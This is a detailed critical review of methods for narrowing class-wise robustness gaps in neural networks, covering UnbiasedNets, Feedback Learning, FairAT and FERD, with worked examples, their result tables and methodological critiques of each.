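Naseer and colleagues summarise the gap in an index called B_R. For each class i, let R_i be the number of inputs that the network misclassifies under noise divided by the number that it classifies correctly. With K classes,

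$$B_R = \max_i \left| \, R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j \, \right|$$

The index is the largest difference between any class and the average of the others. A value of zero means all classes fail equally often.

Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 10% and 20% of the inputs in three classes. The ratios of misclassified to correctly classified inputs are 30/70, 10/90 and 20/80, or 0.429, 0.111 and 0.250. The first class differs from the average of the other two by 0.248, the second by 0.228 and the third by 0.020. B_R is the largest of these differences, 0.248.

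Because R_i is the ratio of errors to correct answers, it grows steeply as errors become common, and it is infinite if the network gets every input in a class wrong. For two classes with error rates of 10% and 30%, B_R is 0.32. At 70% and 90%, the gap is still 20 points but B_R is 6.67. B_R therefore penalises levelling down more than the class gap does. In the earlier example of three networks, B_R is 3.29 before any intervention, 2.32 after levelling down and 1.14 after raising the weakest class, so the levelled-down network still appears to have improved. Because B_R uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show which class is weaker.

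### How many inputs each class gets

The allocation rule divides each class's misclassification percentage by that of the least misclassified class. Percentages of 30, 10 and 20 give a ratio of 3:1:2, so if the second class gets 20 synthetic inputs, the first gets 60 and the third 40. The rule sets only the proportions, and Naseer and colleagues do not report the totals they used.

If the smallest percentage is zero, which could easily happen with small datasets, the rule requires division by zero, and the paper gives no alternative. In a doctoral dissertation, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2025) trained ten networks on the leukaemia data and found that rising noise lowered the probability of a correct diagnosis for the smaller class but not for the larger one. A very small percentage is also a problem, because 0.1% in one class and 30% in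 another give a ratio of 300:1. Dividing by the sum of the percentages instead of the smallest one would give the same proportions in ordinary cases and would fail only if the network made no errors. A class with no errors would then get no synthetic inputs, unless the rule also guaranteed a minimum.

The ratio also depends on the noise level, so the choice of noise level controls how strongly the method favours weak classes. Just above the noise tolerance, all the errors may fall in one class, which would then get all the synthetic inputs. At very high noise, the network may misclassify most inputs in every class, and the rule would then divide the synthetic inputs almost evenly.

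### Which inputs count as valid

UnbiasedNets describes each class's valid input region as a box, with a lower and an upper bound for every feature. The bounds are the smallest and largest values in the class's training data, widened by the noise tolerance at both ends. If readings for one gene run from 300 to 900 and the tolerance is 50, the bounds are 250 and 950. If the tolerance is unknown or very small, the method treats it as zero and keeps the observed range.

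UnbiasedNets widens the range because the network still labels inputs correctly when noise moves them by less than the tolerance. But this guarantee covers only points close to the tested inputs, and a box has corners that may be far from any real input. If a class's inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), its box includes (1, 3), which combines a low value of one feature with a high value of the other. The network's labels are also poor evidence of which inputs belong to a class, particularly a class on which it often fails.

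Next, the method removes overlaps between the ranges of different classes. If one class has values from 2 to 8 and another from 7 to 10, the theorem for partly overlapping ranges reduces them to [2, 7] and [8, 10]. The paper's worked example gives the first range as [0, 7], which must be a mistake, since the theorem keeps each new range inside the old one. If one range lies entirely within another, the method removes the shared part only from the wider range. For example, if one class has the range [0, 10] and another has [4, 6], the first class keeps [0, 4] and [6, 10].

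Real inputs of both classes can have values in the removed part, so the synthetic data misrepresents how these classes overlap. This may be harmless, because Ouyang and colleagues found that synthetic classes further apart than the real ones lowered robust error in their model. Naseer and colleagues did not test the step separately. Their theorems also cover only pairs of classes, and with three classes the result can depend on which pair is processed first. For the ranges [0, 6], [2, 8] and [4, 10], starting with the first pair leaves the middle class with [6, 8], but starting with the last pair leaves it with [2, 4].

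UnbiasedNets then narrows the ranges of some features again to exclude outliers. It uses K-means clustering, which groups data by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the mean of its group. UnbiasedNets picks the features whose farthest value is closest to the centre. According to a diagram in Naseer's dissertation, it then keeps only the values nearest to that centre. Without rescaling, features with small values are likely to rank first. In the larger leukaemia class, the variance of the five genes ranges from about 45,000 to 5.5 million, so the ranking may be a poor guide to which features have the worst outliers.

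The method draws each feature of a new input at random from its final range, with all values equally likely. It then removes near-duplicates by clustering the inputs in each class and keeping one from each cluster, which reduces the class by a set percentage. This step can delete real inputs as well as synthetic ones. To remove half of 40 inputs, it should form 20 clusters, as the diagram for this step shows. The paper's text instead gives the number of clusters as 1/x, where x is the share to remove, which would leave only two inputs.

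Finally, UnbiasedNets compares the correlations between features in the synthetic data with those in the training data. If they differ by more than t percent, it discards the synthetic inputs and generates new ones. The threshold t depends on how much the correlations in the training data differ from those in the test data.

Features drawn independently from a box have no correlation within a class except by chance, so a batch passes this check mainly by luck. Suppose two features have a real correlation of 0.6 and t is 20%, so the check accepts values from 0.48 to 0.72. A batch of 16 independent inputs would pass about 3% of the time, and a batch of 100 less than once in a million attempts. Five features form ten pairs, which makes a match even less likely. A larger t would let more batches through, and t may well be large for tiny datasets, where correlations vary a lot from sample to sample.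 The check also applies to a whole batch, so it cannot identify a single invalid input, whereas constraint-based generators can test each row against known rules.

### Results on leukaemia patients

The Leukemia dataset has 38 training patients, 27 with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) and 11 with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Of the 34 test patients, 20 had ALL and 14 had AML. Naseer and colleagues used the five most informative genes and a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. They also tested the method on Iris, which contains measurements of three kinds of iris flower, with 120 training and 30 test inputs divided equally among the classes. They ran each method ten times and used fewer epochs for larger datasets so that total training would not be longer, which removes a common source of unfair comparisons.

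| Method | B_R on Leukemia | B_R on Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.2228 | 0.4732 |
| Random undersampling | 0.1710 ± 0.07 | 0.5042 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.2213 ± 0.07 | 0.8059 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.1452 ± 0.08 | 0.7709 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.2434 ± 0.06 | not suitable |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.1236 ± 0.05 | 0.4906 ± 0.15 |

On Leukemia, UnbiasedNets reduced the average B_R by 45%, from 0.2228 to 0.1236. If the network never misclassified an ALL patient, this would mean that the share of AML patients it misclassified fell from 18% to 11%. The difference is only about one of the 14 AML patients in the test set.

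The lead over SMOTE is small enough to be due to chance. The two averages differ by 0.022, and with ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.030. The original data has only one B_R value, so it is unclear how much B_R would vary if someone retrained the network on the same 38 patients.

Random oversampling is a more informative comparison. It copies AML patients until the classes are equal, which amounts to reweighting, and it left B_R almost unchanged. UnbiasedNets did better by 0.098, more than three standard errors. SMOTE, which also places inputs at new points, had a lower average B_R than oversampling too. This pattern fits the theory that copies lose influence once a network separates its training classes, while inputs at new points can still move the boundary. The leukaemia network in the FANNet study, which had the same hidden layer and training schedule, did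 classify all its training patients correctly.

However, UnbiasedNets uses the test patients' data to build its training data. It uses them to find the noise tolerance, count misclassifications for the allocation rule and set the correlation threshold. Evaluating it on the same patients is likely to favour it over SMOTE and oversampling, which do not use their data. Repeating the runs does not remove this advantage or show how the results would vary with different patients.

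Naseer and colleagues also advise running the method several times and keeping the dataset that gives the lowest bias. If that choice relied on the test set, almost any method would look effective. When results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Random oversampling, which had no effect on average, would then have a best B_R of about 0.11, half the original value. The best B_R would be about 0.05 for UnbiasedNets and 0.02 for SMOTE, whose results vary more. Choosing the dataset on separate validation inputs would avoid the problem, but with only 38 training patients, few could be set aside.

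The results do not show whether AML patients gained or ALL patients lost, because B_R does not give the accuracy for either class. For accuracy, the paper reports only that every network exceeded 90% on both training and test data, which allows up to three errors on 34 patients. Naseer and colleagues note that a network with equally robust classes may not be the most accurate.

### Results on Iris

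UnbiasedNets did not reduce the gap on Iris, where B_R averaged 0.4906 compared with 0.4732 for the original data. The difference is well within the variation between runs. Iris has classes of equal size, so it resembles the problem on balanced image datasets more closely than Leukemia does.

Naseer and colleagues emphasise that SMOTE and random oversampling did much worse. But these methods need classes of unequal size, so they first drew a random half of the Iris inputs to create an uneven dataset. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of each method with the effect of losing half the real data. The researchers acknowledge that this loss may explain part of the result, but argue that undersampling also removed data and left B_R near its original value. Undersampling removed only 25% of each class, so it is not a fair control for methods that started with half the data.

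SMOTE's standard deviation on Iris, 0.72, is almost as large as its mean. Since B_R cannot be negative, a few runs with very high values probably account for much of the average. With only ten test flowers per class, one more error can also change the index considerably. For example, R_i rises from 1 to 1.5 if the network misclassifies six of the ten flowers instead of five.

No experiment on either dataset compared the allocation rule with an even allocation of inputs from the same generator, so it is unknown whether favouring the weak class contributed anything.

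### Generation and deletion on their own

Two further experiments on Leukemia tested the main parts of the method separately. One only generated AML inputs, and the other only deleted similar inputs from the ALL class. Deletion alone reduced B_R the most, and generation alone reduced it slightly more than the full method did.

The numbers of training epochs suggest how many patients each version used. The original network trained for 80 epochs on 38 patients, so it processed 3,040 patient records in total, counting repeats. The version with generated inputs trained for 56 epochs, which would give almost the same total with 54 patients, or 27 in each class. The version with deletions trained for 138 epochs, which would give almost the same total with 22 patients, or 11 in each class. Both versions therefore seem to have made the classes equal in number, a standard that Naseer and colleagues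 reject as too weak.

If so, generation alone gave the two classes the same weights as random oversampling but a much lower B_R. This is the best evidence in the study that the synthetic inputs themselves had an effect. Similarly, deletion by clustering left the same number of patients as random undersampling but reduced B_R more, so it matters which patients remain. Yet deletion, which adds no synthetic data, did better than generation. Naseer and colleagues advise against using deletion alone because networks usually generalise better with more data, but they do not report accuracies that would show worse generalisation here.

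Naseer's dissertation shows more clearly how shrinking the larger class affects each class. She trained ten networks on all 38 patients and ten after randomly deleting ALL patients until the classes were equal. The networks trained on equal classes were about equally robust to small noise for both types of leukaemia. At higher noise, they diagnosed AML correctly with a probability close to 1, but the probability fell for ALL, so the weakness had moved from AML to ALL. In the experiment that motivated UnbiasedNets, which the dissertation also reports, the originally weaker class remained weaker after a similar deletion. The results may differ because one experiment measured the probability of correct classification and the other examined individual noise patterns that caused errors.

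The dissertation also restates the UnbiasedNets method, but there appears to be no independent replication. The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments on larger tabular datasets with separate validation and test sets.

### Why the method failed on images

Naseer and colleagues also tried UnbiasedNets on MNIST. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on 60,000 handwritten digits and reached 98.78% accuracy on the 10,000 test digits. An FGSM attack gave a B_R of 0.84. They take this value and those for Leukemia and Iris as a sign that bias grows with the number of classes. The comparison is weak because the datasets and attacks differ and a maximum over ten classes tends to be higher than one over two or three.

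The method could not generate realistic digits. People write a 1 upright or slanted, thick or thin, and in slightly different places, so many pixels are black in some examples and white in others, and their ranges cover almost the whole brightness scale. Drawing every pixel independently from these wide ranges produces near-random static. Removing overlaps does not help if two classes have the same range for a pixel, because the theorems apply only when the ranges differ.

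The correlation check also did not work on the digit images. Naseer and colleagues report that the correlations in the training and test digits differed by a factor of about 10⁴ in percentage terms. They suggest that the pixels may be independent or may need preprocessing. The use of percentages is another possible cause, since correlations of 0.0001 in one set and 0.01 in the other differ by 9,900% even though both are practically zero. A 28-by-28-pixel image has more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, many of which may have correlations near zero.

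UnbiasedNets proposes preprocessing the images, setting bounds for groups of correlated features, or adding rules about shape, such as that a 0 consists of a single loop. Its experiments did not include training a network on synthetic digits, so the evidence that the method can narrow a gap comes from the 34 test patients in the Leukemia dataset.

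## Image experiments that add altered copies of training images

UnbiasedNets produced near-random static when it generated each pixel of a digit separately. Altering a real training image can avoid this problem. The only outside information the altered copy adds about its class is the assumption that the alteration leaves the label correct.

### Feedback Learning

*Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Song, Wang and Li, 2019) presented an early method of this kind, a year before Benz and colleagues' study. Song and colleagues knew of no earlier work on differences in robustness between classes. They wanted networks to withstand any distortion, including noise from a poor camera, so they tried to increase the margin, which here means how much an image can change before the network labels it differently.

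They trained a network in the ordinary way and picked 1,500 training images at random. From each image they moved in small steps along a random direction until the network's predicted label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They repeated this for 784 directions on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, all at right angles to one another. On MNIST, 79% of the searches reached their limit without finding another class. On CIFAR-10 only 7% did, while 45% ended in the bird class, 26% in frog and 0.02% in horse.

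Song and colleagues took these figures as a sign that bird fills a large part of the input space and horse a small part. They measured the robustness of class i by the ratio

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j m_{ji} N_{ji}}{\sum_j m_{ij} N_{ij}}$$

where N_ij is the number of searches that started in class i and ended in class j, and m_ij is their average margin. The numerator adds up the margins of all searches that ended in class i, and the denominator adds up those of all searches that left it. They called a class robust if its ratio was above 1 and vulnerable if it was below 1.

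The allocation rule ranks the classes by this ratio. For each source image, Song and colleagues took the 40 directions with the smallest margins and placed a copy at 1.5 to 2 times the margin, just beyond the boundary. Each copy kept the label of its original. On CIFAR-10 the rule gave these numbers:

| Rank by R_i | Source images per class | Copies per class | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 20 | 800 | bird, frog |
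| Middle 30% | 100 | 4,000 | cat, deer, ship |
| Bottom 50% | 150 | 6,000 | airplane, automobile, dog, horse, truck |

They then retrained the network on these 43,600 copies and all the original images. The rule uses only ranks, so it avoids the division by zero that can occur with the UnbiasedNets rule, but it also ignores the size of the differences. On MNIST, the digits 0 and 2 both got the maximum, although their ratios were 0.005 and 0.955.

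More seriously, the ratio seems to favour the wrong classes. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, identify cat, bird and deer as the least robust CIFAR-10 classes after adversarial training, and truck and automobile as the most robust. Feedback Learning gave bird the fewest copies and truck and automobile the most. The starting network's lack of adversarial training doesn't explain the mismatch. When Song and colleagues computed the ratio for an adversarially trained network, automobile had the lowest value of all, 0.007, although Tian and colleagues had found it the most robust class under every attack they tried.

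One cause is the denominator, which grows as a class's own images get farther from the boundary. For example, if the margins into the cat class total 300 and the margins out of it total 600, the ratio is 0.5. If retraining doubled the distance from every cat image to the boundary, and the searches still reached it, the ratio would fall to 0.25. Cats would appear more vulnerable even though they had become harder to misclassify.

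### Why a copy beyond the boundary should move it

Song and colleagues support the method with a proof for a classifier with one layer, f(x) = w·x + b, which assigns an input to class A if f is negative and to class B if f is positive. They push an image of class A across the boundary to a point x_e, where f is positive. One training step on this copy, still labelled A, changes its score by

$$f_{\text{new}}(x_e) - f_{\text{old}}(x_e) = -\alpha\,\delta\,\big(\|x_e\|^2 + 1\big) < 0$$

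where α is the learning rate and δ is a positive factor that depends on the score. The score moves towards A, and the boundary moves with it.

For example, suppose f(x) = x, so the boundary is at 0, and an A image at −1 has a copy at 0.5. If αδ is 0.1, the step changes w from 1 to 0.95 and b from 0 to −0.1. The copy's score falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the boundary moves to about 0.105. The A image now has a larger margin, but any B image between 0 and 0.105 is now misclassified, so the gain for A can lower accuracy on B.

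For deep networks, Song and colleagues repeat the calculation for the last layer and treat the output of the earlier layers as fixed, although training changes all the layers together. This matters little for a single copy, since a small enough gradient step lowers its score in any smooth network. More importantly, the proof does not show that the copies end up on the correct side of the boundary, or that the margin grows in directions nobody searched. Real training combines thousands of copies with real images of neighbouring classes, which push the boundary back.

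An attacker will use those directions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and if the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a typical random direction is about 55 (√3072) times the shortest distance. Choosing the 40 best random directions reduces this ratio, but they are still far from the worst case.

### Results of Feedback Learning

Song and colleagues compared the retrained network with the original and with an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of their tests.

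| Attack or noise | MNIST: original | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: Feedback Learning | CIFAR-10: original | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: Feedback Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.5 | 97.6 | 77.0 | 36.6 | 83.7 | 56.2 |
| PGD | 18.6 | 98.0 | 64.5 | 38.9 | 85.2 | 60.8 |
| CW | 39.4 | 94.5 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 54.2 | 20.3 |
| Uniform noise | 78.2 | 31.1 | 91.1 | 45.4 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
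| Gaussian noise | 77.3 | 34.8 | 90.7 | 79.1 | 86.6 | 90.6 |

Feedback Learning performed best against random noise but was well behind adversarial training against every attack, which is expected because it makes its copies along random directions. It outperformed the original network in every test, but the original network was also trained for fewer steps.

They also used BIM and MIM, which repeat FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The DeepFool figures for CIFAR-10 are identical to the FGSM figures for all three networks, which is probably a copying error. The paper does not state how strong the attacks were, only that they were tuned so that no network would do worse than guessing. The attacks must have been weak on CIFAR-10, because the adversarially trained network kept 85% accuracy under PGD, while Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for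 their own network against their strongest attacks.

Song and colleagues also retrained a network without the rule that favours certain classes, a control that UnbiasedNets lacked. The accuracy table omits this network, but in a separate FGSM test on MNIST, the networks retrained with and without the rule both did better than the original. The other comparisons use average margins, summed over all pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, the totals were 2,035 for the original network, 3,307 without the rule and 4,634 with it. On MNIST, they were 36.2, 35.5 and 39.1. The network without the rule trained on more copies, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the network with the rule had larger totals. A larger total doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to attacks, since the adversarially trained network had the lowest total on MNIST, 31.7, but kept 98% accuracy under PGD.

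The class ratios give even less support to targeting. On CIFAR-10, the five classes that received the most copies all ended with lower ratios in the targeted network than in the network that favoured no class. On MNIST, the rule overshot, taking digits 3 and 4 from the highest ratios, about 7, to the lowest, below 0.01, and raising digits 0 and 1 from below 0.2 to about 30. The standard deviation of the ratios rose from 2.7 to 12.5. Song and colleagues do not report the accuracy of each class under attack, so their results do not establish whether the class gap narrowed.

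### When the old label is wrong

In Feedback Learning, each altered copy keeps the label of its original even though the network predicts another class for it. That label is right only if the network's prediction is wrong. If random noise makes the network classify a picture of a truck as a bird, "truck" is still the better label, because nobody would see a bird. But with enough noise, the picture shows nothing recognisable and no label is right. A handwritten 4 that already resembles a 9 is riskier, since a small change in the right place could turn it into a real 9 with the label 4. Random changes seldom do this, so the old labels are probably safer here than in a method that moves images directly toward the nearest class.

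Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, provide some evidence for this difference. They point out that adversarial training gives a perturbed image the clean image's label even if the perturbation has made its content more ambiguous. If a perturbed cat has a 10% chance of being something else, labelling all such images "cat" makes 10% of those labels wrong. To test the idea, they perturbed a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 16/255 and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The test error eventually began to rise, as it often does when labels are wrong. Gaussian noise with a radius of 80/255 did not have this effect. The test is indirect, because nobody checked the labels by eye.

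Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. For small perturbations, this bound increases with the size of the perturbation and the ambiguity of the original images. Wrong labels may therefore be most common in the classes that a targeted method favours, as with images from a generator.

An alternative is to keep the altered images and change their labels. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, extended each label with a small entry that records how the program altered the image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this raised average accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 29.7% to 67.3%, and clean accuracy from 67.8% to 73.3%, compared with ordinary adversarial training. The standard deviation between classes under attack fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. NSD fell from 0.53 to 0.23, almost entirely because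 the average rose. Without a test such as AutoAttack, it is hard to know how much of the large gain in robustness is real.

### FairAT

Mou and colleagues look for weakness in individual images instead of whole classes. Their method, FairAT, uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An image with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. They call the images with the highest losses "hard examples".

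The press release *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples* (Frontiers Journals, 2025) describes the signal as the network's uncertainty and reports that it closely matches the differences in robustness between classes. Uncertainty is not quite the same as loss, because a network that gives 99% probability to the wrong class is very certain but has a high loss. Mou and colleagues also selected images by the entropy of the prediction, low confidence and a small lead over the second most likely class, none of which requires the correct label. All four signals gave similar results, with worst-class accuracy under 20-step PGD between 33.0% and 34.0%, compared with 22.5% when they altered no images.

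Before each epoch, the researchers compute the loss of every original training image with the network from the previous epoch. They alter the hardest images with Cutout, which blanks out a square patch so that the network has to rely on the rest of the picture, and then train on these and the untouched remainder. Because the altered images replace their originals, the training set and each class stay the same size, so any improvement cannot come from a larger training set or a larger share for the weak classes. The hardest images stayed much the same across epochs. Frontiers Journals lists reducing the computation needed for training among the aims for future work.

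The rest of the procedure is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predictions. TRADES is therefore the baseline that shows what the altered images contribute. Mou and colleagues compared FairAT with it and with two methods that address fairness directly. FRL, from Xu and colleagues, adjusts loss weights and perturbation budgets by class. FAT, from Ma, Wang and Liu, adds a penalty on the variance between the classes' errors under attack, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. These are the accuracies in percent for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

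| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.63 | 73.9 | 45.61 | 19.7 |
| TRADES | 86.22 | 73.8 | 50.76 | 25.2 |
| FRL | 84.34 | 69.9 | 44.83 | 28.7 |
| FAT | 84.10 | 69.1 | 50.45 | 27.7 |
| FairAT | 84.65 | 71.7 | 52.58 | 32.2 |

Mou and colleagues state in their abstract that FairAT improves average robustness by 2.13 points and worst-class robustness by 4.50 points. Both gains are relative to FAT under AutoAttack. FRL has higher worst-class robustness than FAT, and FairAT's worst-class lead over FRL is 3.5 points. Compared with TRADES, FairAT is 1.82 points more robust on average and 7.0 points more robust in the worst class, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower on average and 2.1 points lower in the worst class.

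This does not look like levelling down. If the weakest class is the same for TRADES and FairAT, its gain of 7 points adds 0.7 points to the average, so the other nine classes must have gained about 1.2 points each on average. The result is less favourable to the other classes on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, where the worst class gained 9.4 points and the average rose by 0.94. The other nine together therefore neither gained nor lost, though some may have become weaker. Average clean accuracy on this network rose by 0.2 points.

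The lead over FAT also depends on the attack. With the WRN-28-10, FairAT leads in the worst class by only 0.3 points under FGSM and 0.9 under PGD, but by 3.2 under CW and 4.5 under AutoAttack, so the lead does not come from resisting only weak attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same comparison under AutoAttack gives FairAT a lead of just 0.5 points in the worst class but 2.5 points on average.

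The paper's tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. They also don't include a network trained with Cutout applied to the same number of randomly chosen images. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain over TRADES comes from choosing hard examples and how much from Cutout itself.

### Choosing classes or choosing images

An image's class is only a rough guide to whether a network is vulnerable to attacks on it. In the CIFAR-10 results from Zhi and colleagues, attacks succeeded on about 788 of the 1,000 cat test images and 281 of the 1,000 ships. Applied to these images, a rule that favours cats over ships would make some of its copies from the 212 cats that were already robust, and few from the 281 vulnerable ships. A rule that selects vulnerable images would still choose almost three cats for every ship, without needing class weights. It would also avoid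 relying on a flawed class score, such as the ratio in Feedback Learning.

The results above can't show which approach is better, because Song and colleagues used ordinary training and weak attacks, while FairAT combines adversarial training with a different alteration. A direct test would train two networks with the same number of images altered in the same way, choosing the images by class for one network and by loss for the other.

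Selecting by loss has its own risk, because images with a high loss may be mislabelled, or so unusual that learning them does not help with other images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 images raised average robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

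They attribute this to memorisation. An adversarially trained network could reach up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them, but scored 0% if it had not. Training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.7% on the test set, below the 10% expected from guessing, while training on only the 10,000 easiest gave 39.6%.

FairAT improves robustness while keeping the hard images, which is surprising if those images are harmful. Cutout may explain this, since a network cannot easily memorise an image that is missing different patches each time. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the hard images unaltered but softened their labels, so that the network no longer had to be fully confident about them. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the images did, with only a marginal loss of clean accuracy. Nobody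 has shown that Cutout works in FairAT for the same reason, but if it does, adding exact copies of the hard images would probably reduce robustness.

Removing hard images might also widen the class gap. Hard images are probably more common among cats than among cars, so removing them would leave the network with fewer cats to learn from. The results from Lee and colleagues are averages over all classes, which could still rise if the stronger classes gained enough.

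## Image experiments with a generator that favours weak classes

FairAT and Feedback Learning alter real images, while *FERD* trains a network only on generated images and produces more of them for weak classes. Its method is a form of distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Distillation normally uses the teacher's training images, but these are often unavailable, so data-free methods train a generator to produce substitutes.

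The researchers first tested five data-free methods that generate equal numbers of images for every class. The students were weak on the same classes as the teacher, and their robustness gaps between classes were much wider than the teacher's. FERD therefore varies the number of images by class.

### How FERD sets each class's share

FERD attacks the generated images with 20-step PGD, using the teacher as the target. For each attacked image i it computes a margin m_i, which here means the teacher's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the attack succeeded. The weakness D_c of class c is the average of −m_i over its N_c images, and a softmax turns these averages into shares:

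$$D_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(-m_i), \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{D_c}}{\sum_k e^{D_k}}$$

If three classes have averages of −0.2, 0 and 0.5, the exponentials are 0.82, 1 and 1.65, and the shares are 24, 29 and 48%. Every class gets some images and, unlike the UnbiasedNets rule, this one cannot divide by zero. But the shares depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a teacher's scores would not change the label it gives any image, but it would change the averages to −0.4, 0 and 1, and the shares to 15, 23 and 62%.

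On CIFAR-10, the weakest class's share reached 31.4%. The paper calls it the fourth class, which is cat in the dataset's usual order. The other nine classes then averaged 7.6% each, about a quarter less than the 10% each would get from an even split.

The weakness signal comes from the teacher, which does not change during distillation. If the extra images made the student stronger on cats than on birds, the rule would still favour cats. Measuring margins on the student would allow a correction. However, the signal uses only generated images, so the shares, unlike those in UnbiasedNets, do not depend on the test set.

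An appendix to the conference version of *FERD* gives a theoretical argument for targeting. It compares one small training step under each allocation and finds that targeting lowers the loss of the weak class k by more if

$$\Big(p_k-\frac1C\Big)\|g_k\|^2+\sum_{c\ne k}\Big(p_c-\frac1C\Big)\,g_k\cdot g_c \;>\; 0$$

where C is the number of classes and g_c is the gradient of class c's loss. The first term is positive because the weak class has more than an even share. The sum can be negative if training on other classes also helps the weak one, since those classes now supply fewer images. The researchers assume that the first term is larger. Even so, the argument covers only the weak class, and it would hold equally well if the trainer raised that class's weight in the loss without generating anything.

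### How the generator makes its images

The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One is low when the teacher gives an image its intended label. Another penalises images that produce signals in the teacher with a different mean or variance from those recorded for real training images in its batch normalisation layers. Only these two losses check realism and labelling, and both depend on the teacher, so an image that the teacher misclassifies as a cat can pass both.

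The stored statistics may also work against targeting. They describe training data with equal numbers of every class, whereas nearly a third of FERD's images may be cats. A realistic batch with that many cats would not match the stored averages, so the penalty may make the cat images look more like other classes.

A third loss is meant to favour images on which the teacher and student disagree, so that the student always has something to learn. The formula as printed would do the opposite, because it adds the disagreement to a total that the generator minimises, so a minus sign is probably missing.

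The fourth loss concerns features that an attacker can easily change. FERD adds random noise to each channel of the teacher's last convolutional layer and increases it as far as possible while the teacher still predicts the right label. Channels that tolerate little noise count as non-robust. FERD then computes the teacher's class probabilities from these channels alone and measures their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a uniform distribution. With ten classes, the divergence is 0 if every class gets 10%, and 0.79 if dog gets 70% and the others share the rest equally. A cat image therefore has a high loss if its non-robust channels give dog a high probability. This may make the generator produce fewer cats that look like dogs, although the test set will contain such cats.

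FERD also changes the attack used to train the student. Ordinary PGD tends to push images towards the classes that are easiest to reach. FERD instead looks for an attacked image x′, within the budget around the generated image x, that raises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U,f(x')\big)$$

where f is the teacher's prediction and U is the uniform distribution. The first term rewards a change in the prediction, and the second penalises predictions concentrated on a few classes. The researchers set γ to 0.5, because values of 0.7 or 0.9 weakened the attack too much. The attack uses the teacher's gradients, so it may miss changes that would do the student more harm.

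The student learns to match the teacher's output on the unattacked generated image, whether the student is given that image or its attacked copy. The unattacked images account for five sixths of the student's loss and the attacked copies for one sixth.

### Results against other data-free methods

The researchers used a WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher and two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, as students. The strongest of the seven rival methods on CIFAR-10 was DFHL, which trains on images that leave the teacher uncertain. The conference version of *FERD* gives these accuracies in percent:

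| Student | Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class | AutoAttack, NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DFHL | 74.42 | 58.6 | 36.39 | 18.5 | 0.351 |
| ResNet-18 | FERD | 79.26 | 65.9 | 40.12 | 20.8 | 0.325 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DFHL | 70.83 | 50.6 | 32.58 | 13.7 | 0.368 |
| MobileNet-V2 | FERD | 78.34 | 64.1 | 38.06 | 20.3 | 0.349 |

In the 2025 preprint, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.6% for ResNet-18 and 20.1% for MobileNet-V2, compared with the same DFHL figures. In both versions, FERD improved on DFHL for the weakest class and on average, so it did not level down. The abstract on the *FERD* conference page still gives the preprint's largest worst-class gains, 15.1 points under FGSM and 6.4 under AutoAttack, whereas the final paper gives 11.3 and 6.6.

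The lead on ResNet-18 is fragile. It amounts to 23 of the 1,000 test images in one class, and it shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers used a larger teacher. It also depends on how they weighted the generator's four losses. With all the weights at 1, the worst class scored 16.9%, which is below DFHL's score. Across nine settings, the worst class's score ranged from 11.8% to 20.8%, and the researchers adopted the setting with the highest score. The paper doesn't describe using separate validation images to choose it.

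The ResNet-18 results are also odd, because the worst class scored 20.8% under AutoAttack but 20.4% under PGD and 19.3% under CW. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as CW on every class, so its worst-class score should not be higher. If the discrepancy comes from an error, that error could be almost as large as the lead over DFHL.

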